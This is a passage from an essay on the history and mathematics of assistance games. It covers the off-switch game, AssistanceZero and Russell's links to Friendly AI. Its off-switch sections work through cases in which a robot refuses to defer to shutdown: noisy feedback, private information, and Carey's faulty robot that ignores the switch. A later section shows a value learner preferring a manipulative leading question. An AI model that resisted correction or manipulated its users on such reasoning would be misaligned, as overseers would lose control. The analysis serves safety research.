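| Mean-reward theorem | Boutilier, for one decision; Ramachandran and Amir, for MDPs | Yes |
| Shared payoff | Economic theory of teams; Fern and colleagues' assistant | Only in shared control |
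| Learning during action | POMDPs; Fern and colleagues; shared control | Only in shared control |
| Human as a player | Game theory; cooperative games with private information | No |
| Teaching | Research on optimal teaching | In part |

Team theorists had studied players who share a payoff but have different information since at least Roy Radner's work in 1962. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead compared their game with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee. The employee has desires of her own, so their interests would conflict even if they knew everything about each other. The robot in an assistance game has no objective besides the human's, so it can fail the human only because it lacks information.

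Some IRL researchers had already studied several agents at once. In 2010 Natarajan and colleagues inferred the shared reward of a group of cooperating agents. Three of them, Natarajan, Judah and Tadepalli, had also developed the hidden-goal assistant with Fern, so they knew both fields six years before the assistance game. Their work was among the closest to it, but their IRL learner only watched the agents without helping them, and they modelled the assistant's user as part of the environment.

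IRL research had already partly covered teaching. Computer scientists had studied since the 1990s how to choose the examples from which a learner learns fastest. In 2012 Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes, who had earlier let an IRL learner choose its own demonstrations, applied this research to teaching rewards. Their teacher picked the starting points that would leave the learner least uncertain, and an expert then demonstrated the best path from each. That teacher aimed for efficient learning, whereas the human in the assistance game teaches only as far as it increases the shared reward, and she may give up some reward on her own turn to teach.

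Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore took most of their description of the robot's ignorance from IRL, and most of the game's cooperative features from elsewhere. They were the first to combine all seven ingredients in one model. They also used it to prove, for the first time, that the robot's belief about θ is enough for optimal play and that an expert demonstration can be the wrong response to a robot that uses IRL. The second result depends on IRL more than the table suggests, because they had to know how IRL assumed demonstrators behave before they could ask whether demonstrators should behave that way.

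The 2016 game also generalised an older model, the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described that model as a special case in which θ is a goal and the human does not act strategically. *AssistanceZero* credits both groups with introducing assistance games under different names. The 2016 paper cites Boutilier for his work on coordination between agents, but it does not mention his 2002 work on preference elicitation or the shared-control work of Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell.

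### The off-switch game

The best-known application of the assistance game has only one decision for each player. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot deciding whether to take an action. The action is worth *u* to the human, who knows *u*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over *u*. The robot can act at once, which may involve disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

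A rational human allows the action only if *u* is at least 0, so waiting produces *u* when *u* is positive and 0 when it is negative. Its expected value is

E[max(u, 0)]

For any *u*, max(u, 0) is at least as large as both *u* and 0. Its average is therefore at least E[u], the value of acting at once, and at least 0, the value of switching off. If the robot thinks that *u* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

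In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) repeats an example from a book by Russell in which a robot can book an expensive hotel for its user. The booking's value to the user, *u*, is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that the user approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

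The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on *u*. If the robot treated the off switch as a random event independent of *u*, with probability *p* that the action goes ahead, waiting would be worth p × E[u], which is never more than the better of acting at once and switching itself off. The robot has to interpret being switched off as evidence that its action was a bad idea, much as an IRL learner interprets behaviour as evidence about a reward.

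The rest of the argument comes from decision theory. Neth relates it to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. The assistant that asked before deleting old drafts reasoned the same way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. Suppose the robot's belief about *u* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(u) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *u*, and π′(u) the rate at which this probability rises with *u*. The advantage of waiting over the next-best option is then

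σ² × E[π′(u)] − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human's decision is sensitive to *u*. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. If the second term is larger, the robot should not wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to press a red button, so the car should not give the toddler one.

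Designers could make a robot defer more often by making it less certain, but this also makes it less useful, because it gets worse at choosing which action to propose. In simulations with a population of customers, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian posterior. Making it defer more strongly lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

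### When the robot would not defer

The theorem assumes that the human makes no mistakes and that asking is free. A small failure of either assumption can be enough. Neth considers a hotel for which *u* is uniform between −10 and 90. The robot is 90 per cent sure that the user will like it, and booking at once is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now let the user's answer be misleading with probability ε, perhaps because the robot mishears her or because she is not honest about what she wants. Asking is then worth

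0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. A fee of 1 for the user's time would have the same effect. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Freedman and Gleave made the general point in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game require human feedback to be free.

Even if 2 per cent of the user's answers are misleading, the robot loses nothing by listening to her, as long as it can still book the hotel whatever she says. If it defers to her, it gives up that freedom. A robot can therefore meet all of Good's conditions and be willing to learn, yet still refuse to let itself be stopped.

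One response is that a robot should overrule a person who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts that this can be rational and can look acceptable to an observer if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to remove the need to specify a machine's objective exactly, and a prior over human preferences may be just as hard to get right.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief about *u*, not just a normal distribution, and represents human irrationality as a random utility function. Whether the robot defers then depends on its confidence in its own decision and in the human's. Neth adds that a robot may not value information if it does not maximise expected utility. For example, a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Even a robot that maximises expected utility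 can have reason to refuse free information if it is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, kept the human perfectly rational but gave the robot information that she lacks. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the deletion code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

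| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the user should say yes only on version 2.0, and the pair gets (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the robot instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the robot knew nothing relevant that the user did not, it could always defer without loss. But in intermediate cases, giving the user more information, or the robot less, can mean that the robot defers less often under the best policy.

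*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the robot itself can be faulty. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a tenth of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It then takes the risky action whatever the human tells it and whatever it believes about θ. The error occurs when θ is 1 in 5 per cent of cases, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The most anyone can gain in this game is 2. An off switch does not help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it.

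The human can do better if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch. She orders the safe action and then a shutdown, which gets her 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. This protection disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

Carey's objection seems to me the most damaging for a safety argument. In the file example, the robot acts without asking because that is better for the user. Carey's robot ignores the user because its model is wrong, which is when she most needs to be able to stop it. The off-switch theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the robot's belief about *u* is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed wrong models as future work. They also noted that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *u*. With another source, a robot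 might disable the switch, learn about *u* and then decide for itself.

### Larger games

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very small settings, typically with around ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* describes a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant does not know what the house should look like. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns 1, and each mistake loses 1. The assistant can dig a foundation knowing very little about the house, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

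The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It learned to build houses when given the design, but was almost no help without it. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do little or nothing. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7 per cent of the house.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it can work out from the rules what each move leads to. An assistant knows neither the reward nor what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero's network also predicts the blocks in the finished house and the person's next action. With the same simulated person, this assistant built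 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

The researchers also had to improve the simulated person. Models that maximised reward built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Combining imitation with planning matched people's pace and predicted their actions nearly as well as imitation alone. The researchers used this combined model to compare their assistant with two others. One had learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as code-completion tools do, and the other had additional training on recordings of an expert human assistant.

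| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and expert examples | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated the assistance-game version 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 1.7 for the version trained on expert examples and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game version than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after someone had removed one or two wrong ones. The researchers did not compare it with an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, because they found that method hard to apply to a two-player game.

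This success came from a simpler problem than the 2016 one. The researchers fixed a model of the person and then looked for the assistant's best response, which turns the game into a POMDP, as in Fern and colleagues' work. They cite the 2016 paper for the claim that an optimal human policy can depend only on the state and θ. In that paper's result, the policy can also depend on the assistant's belief, and a person who ignores that belief cannot adjust her teaching to what the assistant already knows.

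The researchers suggest training language models in a similar way. Chat messages would be the actions, and θ would be a description of a task that only the simulated user could see. A second language model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to deceive the user, since fooling her would not raise its score. This would work only if both the judge and the simulated user were good enough.

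*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) returned to the problem of two players who have to learn to cooperate. The players repeat a short game many times. In each round, the human sees θ, which may change between rounds, and acts, and then the assistant responds. Unlike the robot of 2016, the assistant then sees the reward. At first the two have no common language, so the human's actions mean nothing to the assistant beyond their direct effects.

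With ten possible values of θ and five actions each for the human and the assistant, there are already about 30 billion pairs of policies. The researchers avoid searching them all by using a property called submodularity. The assistant's policy is like a menu that lists one response to each human action, and the human picks whatever suits her current θ. The more good items the menu already has, the less a new one adds, and efficient methods exist for problems with this property.

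Their algorithms guarantee about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a shortfall per round that becomes negligible as the game goes on. Ignoring logarithmic factors, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 reduces the bound on this shortfall by a factor of about three, or about ten if the players agree on a code beforehand. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

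The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms that adapt quickly when the best response changes. The human has a harder task, because she has to calculate good policies for both players, follow her own, and change it rarely enough for the assistant to adapt.

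## How concern about AI risk entered the work

Russell was asking what would happen if AI succeeded before he posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. His 1994 textbook with Norvig has a section called "What if we do succeed?". He told Quanta Magazine in 2015 that he had felt people in AI weren't really thinking about this. He also ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), the workshop left him with the impression that most of the field had little interest in AI's long-term effects. But his 1998 proposal of inverse reinforcement learning, which discusses horses' changes of gait, doesn't mention danger.

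The two subjects appear together in the textbook's third edition, dated 2010, which discusses Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and cites his 2008 paper on AI as a global risk. Russell and Norvig warn there that it is hard to specify the right utility function for a powerful machine. They add, in a single sentence, that techniques such as apprenticeship learning let a designer specify one by example. Either Russell or Norvig may have written that sentence, and it describes a machine that learns a utility function rather than one that remains uncertain about it.

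### From a worry about values to a broad prior

In February 2014, Russell told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that it was unclear how to write a utility function that would not lead a machine to unacceptable decisions. Reinforcement learning would not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to define when the machine gets a reward. He cited the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip argument, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. Russell thought the only available model for giving a machine sensible values was bringing up children, which is far from perfect.

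IRL does not appear in GiveWell's notes of the conversation. The notes cover only the main points, so Russell may have brought it up, but one would expect to find it in a discussion of how a machine could acquire values. He said that research on AI risk lacked a technical framework. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat to create one, and expected useful results to take a few years.

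That November, in a comment for the online magazine Edge, Russell credited Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the serious arguments for concern. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Russell added that if a machine's objective depends on only some of the things it controls, the machine will often push the others to extremes. A car designed only to minimise journey time, for example, will leave no gap to the car in front if tailgating saves a second. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, presented the comment as describing its own position. Russell wanted machines that were "provably aligned with human values", but did not say how to build them.

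In a January 2015 essay for Edge's annual question, he suggested a form of IRL as one possibility and related it to preference elicitation and to structural estimation in economics. The essay contains the coffee example that the 2016 paper later used. The robot's task is to learn its part in a decision problem that it shares with people, with the aim of maximising human values. If its designers gave it "very broad priors" over those values and made it averse to risk, it would talk to people at length and study their history and literature before it did anything serious.

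This is objective uncertainty, a year and a half before the assistance game.

On 3 January 2015 Russell also gave a talk titled *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* at a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. His slides of the same title list "Cooperative IRL" and a "Broad Bayesian prior for human payoff". The slides are undated, and he gave several later talks under that title, so they may not be exactly what the audience in Puerto Rico saw.

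The cooperative IRL on the slides differs somewhat from the 2016 game. It aims to learn a reward function for several agents such that their Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone, give people the best outcome. In the 2016 game, the human and the robot share the human's reward. The slides and the Edge essay also rely on risk aversion to make the machine careful, whereas the 2016 robot maximises expected reward and asks or waits only because it can still learn something.

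Russell included the idea in a grant proposal to the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the conference. The core of the work was to be a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of IRL, according to the abstract reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (2016). Krakovna's *AI Risk Why and How* reports that 37 of about 300 teams that applied were awarded grants in July 2015. The amount recommended for Russell's project was $342,727. The assistance game therefore came out of a project on AI safety, even if its mathematics originated elsewhere.

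The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence opened at Berkeley in August 2016 with a grant of over $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had posted their preprint that June, so this line of work came before the centre and led to it.

### What Russell remembered later

Russell's own account starts slightly earlier, in 2013. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, he recalls first trying out his ideas about AI's future in public that year, at an art gallery in London. He has also described riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal the same year, when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience. He then wondered how a machine could know what that was.

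Nobody can check what Russell thought on the train, but he did hold a visiting chair in Paris at about that time. The notes of February 2014 also fit his account, since they show that he had the question and was not satisfied with the answers. They fit less well with the idea that he already saw IRL as the answer in 2013. Judging by the documents alone, he made the connection in earnest between February 2014 and January 2015, although his textbook had touched on it about five years earlier.

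Other people's accounts mostly describe when Stuart Russell became known for his views on AI risk. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) says he had become an influential voice on alignment in the previous five years. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treats the existence of his book *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about, a role that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had filled before.

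### Twenty-eight references

The June 2016 preprint on the assistance game has 28 references. Nine are about inferring rewards or payoffs from behaviour, six are about teaching or communicating, and five are about incentives between employers and employees. Only two, Wiener's 1960 article and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, are mainly about what machines might do to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Bostrom in a single clause, about the long-term implications of solving the value alignment problem. They do not cite Yudkowsky, Dewey, Omohundro or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

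The paper gives Wiener the most prominent place. It opens with his warning, and its last sentence answers him by proposing that designers build a machine that provably converges to the right purpose, rather than put a specific purpose into it. But this prominence is poor evidence of how Russell came to the problem. Russell does not mention Wiener in the GiveWell notes, the two pieces for Edge, the slides or the 2015 Quanta interview. He mentions Bostrom in all of them except the slides, which use the paperclip example without attributing it. Wiener's article is better evidence that a reader of *Science* could have worried about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960, though it did not propose making the machine uncertain about that purpose.

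The missing names do not show that Friendly AI had no part in the work. The preprint also leaves out Rust, Sargent, and Keeney and Raiffa, all of whom Russell had cited in 1998 and obviously still knew about. Conference papers have little room, and formal papers mainly cite the results they use. The omission is evidence against the claim that the proofs depend on a theorem from the Friendly AI literature. They extend theorems by Nayyar and colleagues and by Ramachandran and Amir, and the paper cites both.

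Russell knew about Friendly AI. The 2010 textbook that discusses it is among the 28 references, cited for an example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt so that it can clean it up again. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Yudkowsky, Dewey and Bostrom as attending with him. He also wrote an article with Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark, which *AI Magazine* published in 2015. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) argue in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that work on the safety of highly capable AI is worthwhile as long as the chance of building it is not negligible, much as people insure their homes against fires that probably won't happen.

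Russell's other papers from these years do cite the Friendly AI tradition. The article with Dewey and Tegmark takes the word "corrigible", for a machine that does not resist correction, from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and others. *The Off-Switch Game*, which came out five months after the assistance game paper, cites the same 2015 paper and Omohundro. Soares and his co-authors had looked for a way to make a machine indifferent to being switched off, and Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues offered uncertainty about the objective as an alternative. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues were evidently willing to cite MIRI when it had published formal work on their exact subject, so it is less likely that they left it out of the earlier paper to hide a debt. They may have thought that MIRI had nothing comparable on learning from a person's behaviour.

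### Uncertain goals in Friendly AI

Yudkowsky had proposed a machine with uncertain goals in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document he published online. He wanted the machine to treat its present goals as an approximation, possibly a bad one, to something outside itself. It would treat its programmers' statements as evidence about that thing, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. If a programmer told it that a goal was wrong, it would have its own reason to listen, because the correction would probably bring its goals closer to what they were supposed to be.

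Yudkowsky's reasoning is close to that of the off-switch game, which appeared 15 years later. He described it in words, without an algorithm or a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. Boutilier's system for recommending products, which did have the mathematics, appeared a year after Yudkowsky's description.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, gave a formula for an agent with uncertain goals. He started from I. J. Good's prediction that machines able to improve themselves would far surpass human intelligence, after which a great deal would depend on what the machines valued. He objected to giving such a machine a reward signal because it might take control of the signal instead of doing what the designers wanted. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* quotes his alternative, in which the agent gets "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each.

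Let *h* be a complete history of everything the agent does and observes, from its first action to its last. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ_h P₁(h | past, a) × [ Σ_U P₂(U | h) × U(h) ]

P₁ is the probability of each history, given what has happened so far and the action being considered. P₂ is the probability that U is the right utility function, given that history. The part in square brackets is therefore the average utility of a history, using the beliefs the agent would have at the end of it.

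The kitchen robot gave coffee a probability of 0.6 and tea 0.4. If it asks, the two main histories are that it hears "coffee" and makes coffee, or hears "tea" and makes tea. Both score well, so asking comes out best under Dewey's formula, as it did in the earlier calculation. The agent asks because it judges an action by the utility function it will have afterwards, as *Value learners and wireheading* explains.

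### The formula and the reward posterior

Dewey's agent and the apprentice of Ramachandran and Amir both average over possible objectives, but most of the terms differ.

| Term | Dewey's agent | Ramachandran and Amir's apprentice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible objectives | Utility functions over whole histories | Reward functions over the states of an MDP |
| Evidence | Everything the agent does and observes | An expert's states and actions |
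| Link from objective to evidence | Left open | Boltzmann rationality |
| Environment | Uncertain, with probabilities P₁ | Known |
| Learning during action | Yes | No |

If P₂ did not depend on the history, the part in brackets would be the average utility function, Σ_U P₂(U) × U(h). The agent could treat that average as its known objective, as the apprentice can under the mean-reward theorem. Dewey's agent can make use of its uncertainty because its actions affect its later beliefs. Even so, the part in brackets is a single number for each history, so a designer who could compute these numbers in advance could give them to the agent as a fixed utility function over histories, and the agent would behave identically.

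Dewey did not say how P₂ should turn observations into beliefs about what is valuable, and this missing behaviour model is the largest gap in his formula. Suppose that the kitchen robot's coffee is stale, so that the right drink is worth 10 to a tea drinker but only 6 to a coffee drinker, and that asking questions carries no penalty. An honest question has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. The robot could also ask a leading question, to which everyone answers "tea". If P₂ takes every answer at face value, the robot expects to become certain that it is serving a tea drinker, so it values the leading question at 10 and prefers it to the honest one.

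A robot with a proper behaviour model knows that coffee drinkers would say "tea" too. That answer would leave its belief at 0.6 and 0.4, and the best it could do is make tea, for an expected value of 4, so it asks the honest question instead. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studied this problem and looked for conditions under which an agent that learns its values would have no motive to manipulate the learning.

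IRL connects what people want with what they do, which Dewey's work did not. Ramachandran and Amir's version of IRL, however, had no agent that kept learning while it acted, as Dewey's did. By 2007, Fern and colleagues had combined both features in one model, but it handled only a short list of goals, and they were not considering AI risk.

### The route through Bostrom

Russell could most easily have learned of Dewey's idea from *Superintelligence*. Its chapter on how to give a machine values discusses value learning and explains a version of Dewey's formula. Russell wrote an endorsement for the book, so he presumably knew at least its main arguments. It came out in the summer of 2014, after the GiveWell conversation, whose record doesn't mention IRL, and before the Edge essay, which mentions broad priors over human values.

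The timing is suggestive, but in those months Russell was also writing and speaking about AI risk for the public, and anyone who does that soon has to answer the question of what should be done. He answered by writing about preference elicitation and structural estimation, neighbouring fields whose work he had cited in 1998, and did not use Bostrom's or Dewey's terms. The 2016 paper cites Bostrom's book as a whole, on what is at stake, so we cannot tell from the citation whether anyone at Berkeley used the chapter on values.

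Dewey himself was another possible route, since he and Russell were working together in 2015. But Russell already had his essay, and probably his slides, by the time of the Puerto Rico conference, so later contacts cannot explain them. In mid-2016, for instance, Russell spoke in a colloquium series on safe AI that MIRI helped to organise (his slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, are on MIRI's website), but the assistance game was finished or nearly so by then.

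### How much Friendly AI contributed

Russell and the Friendly AI writers may have arrived independently at the idea of a machine that is uncertain of its objective. The best evidence is that other people did. Boutilier, Fern and colleagues, and the researchers who built shared control for robot arms all made machines that served an objective the machines did not know, and all did so for practical reasons. Russell knew the decision theory behind the first of these designs, which extended work by his former student Parr. But he also knew about Friendly AI, which his own textbook had described by 2010. And he had had IRL for some sixteen years before he published a machine that stayed unsure of its objective, by which time he had already begun to write about AI risk.

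Alternatively, the Friendly AI tradition may have influenced the question Russell asked but not the mathematics he used to answer it. The best evidence is his slides, where his discussion of the danger covers paperclips, machines that protect their goals and acquire resources, and the option of sealing a machine off from the world. Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky had been writing about these topics for years. For a remedy, he turns to IRL, Nash equilibria and Bayesian priors. The 2016 paper also cites Bostrom for the stakes and IRL for the method.

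But the proposal that a machine should be unsure of its goal is an idea about design, not a question or a piece of mathematics. Russell could have taken it from Yudkowsky or Dewey, developed it using IRL, and produced a paper with exactly these references. The question was also partly his own, because he had been asking about the consequences of success since 1994, before Yudkowsky had written anything on the subject.

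The case for direct influence is that Russell had the opportunity to pick up the idea. It was in print in 2001, 2011 and 2014, the last time in a book he endorsed, and he knew several of the people who held it. But no document from the time records him taking it from them. The resemblance between his broad prior and Dewey's pool of utility functions also has a simpler explanation. Anyone trained in Bayesian decision theory will put a probability distribution over a utility function they don't know, as Boutilier did nine years before Dewey.

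The documents best fit the view that concern about AI risk influenced the question Russell asked, because this explains both why he returned to inverse reinforcement learning when he did and why he wrote about it as he did. It is harder to say where he got the idea of leaving the machine uncertain about its objective. The best place to look would be his drafts and letters from the second half of 2014.
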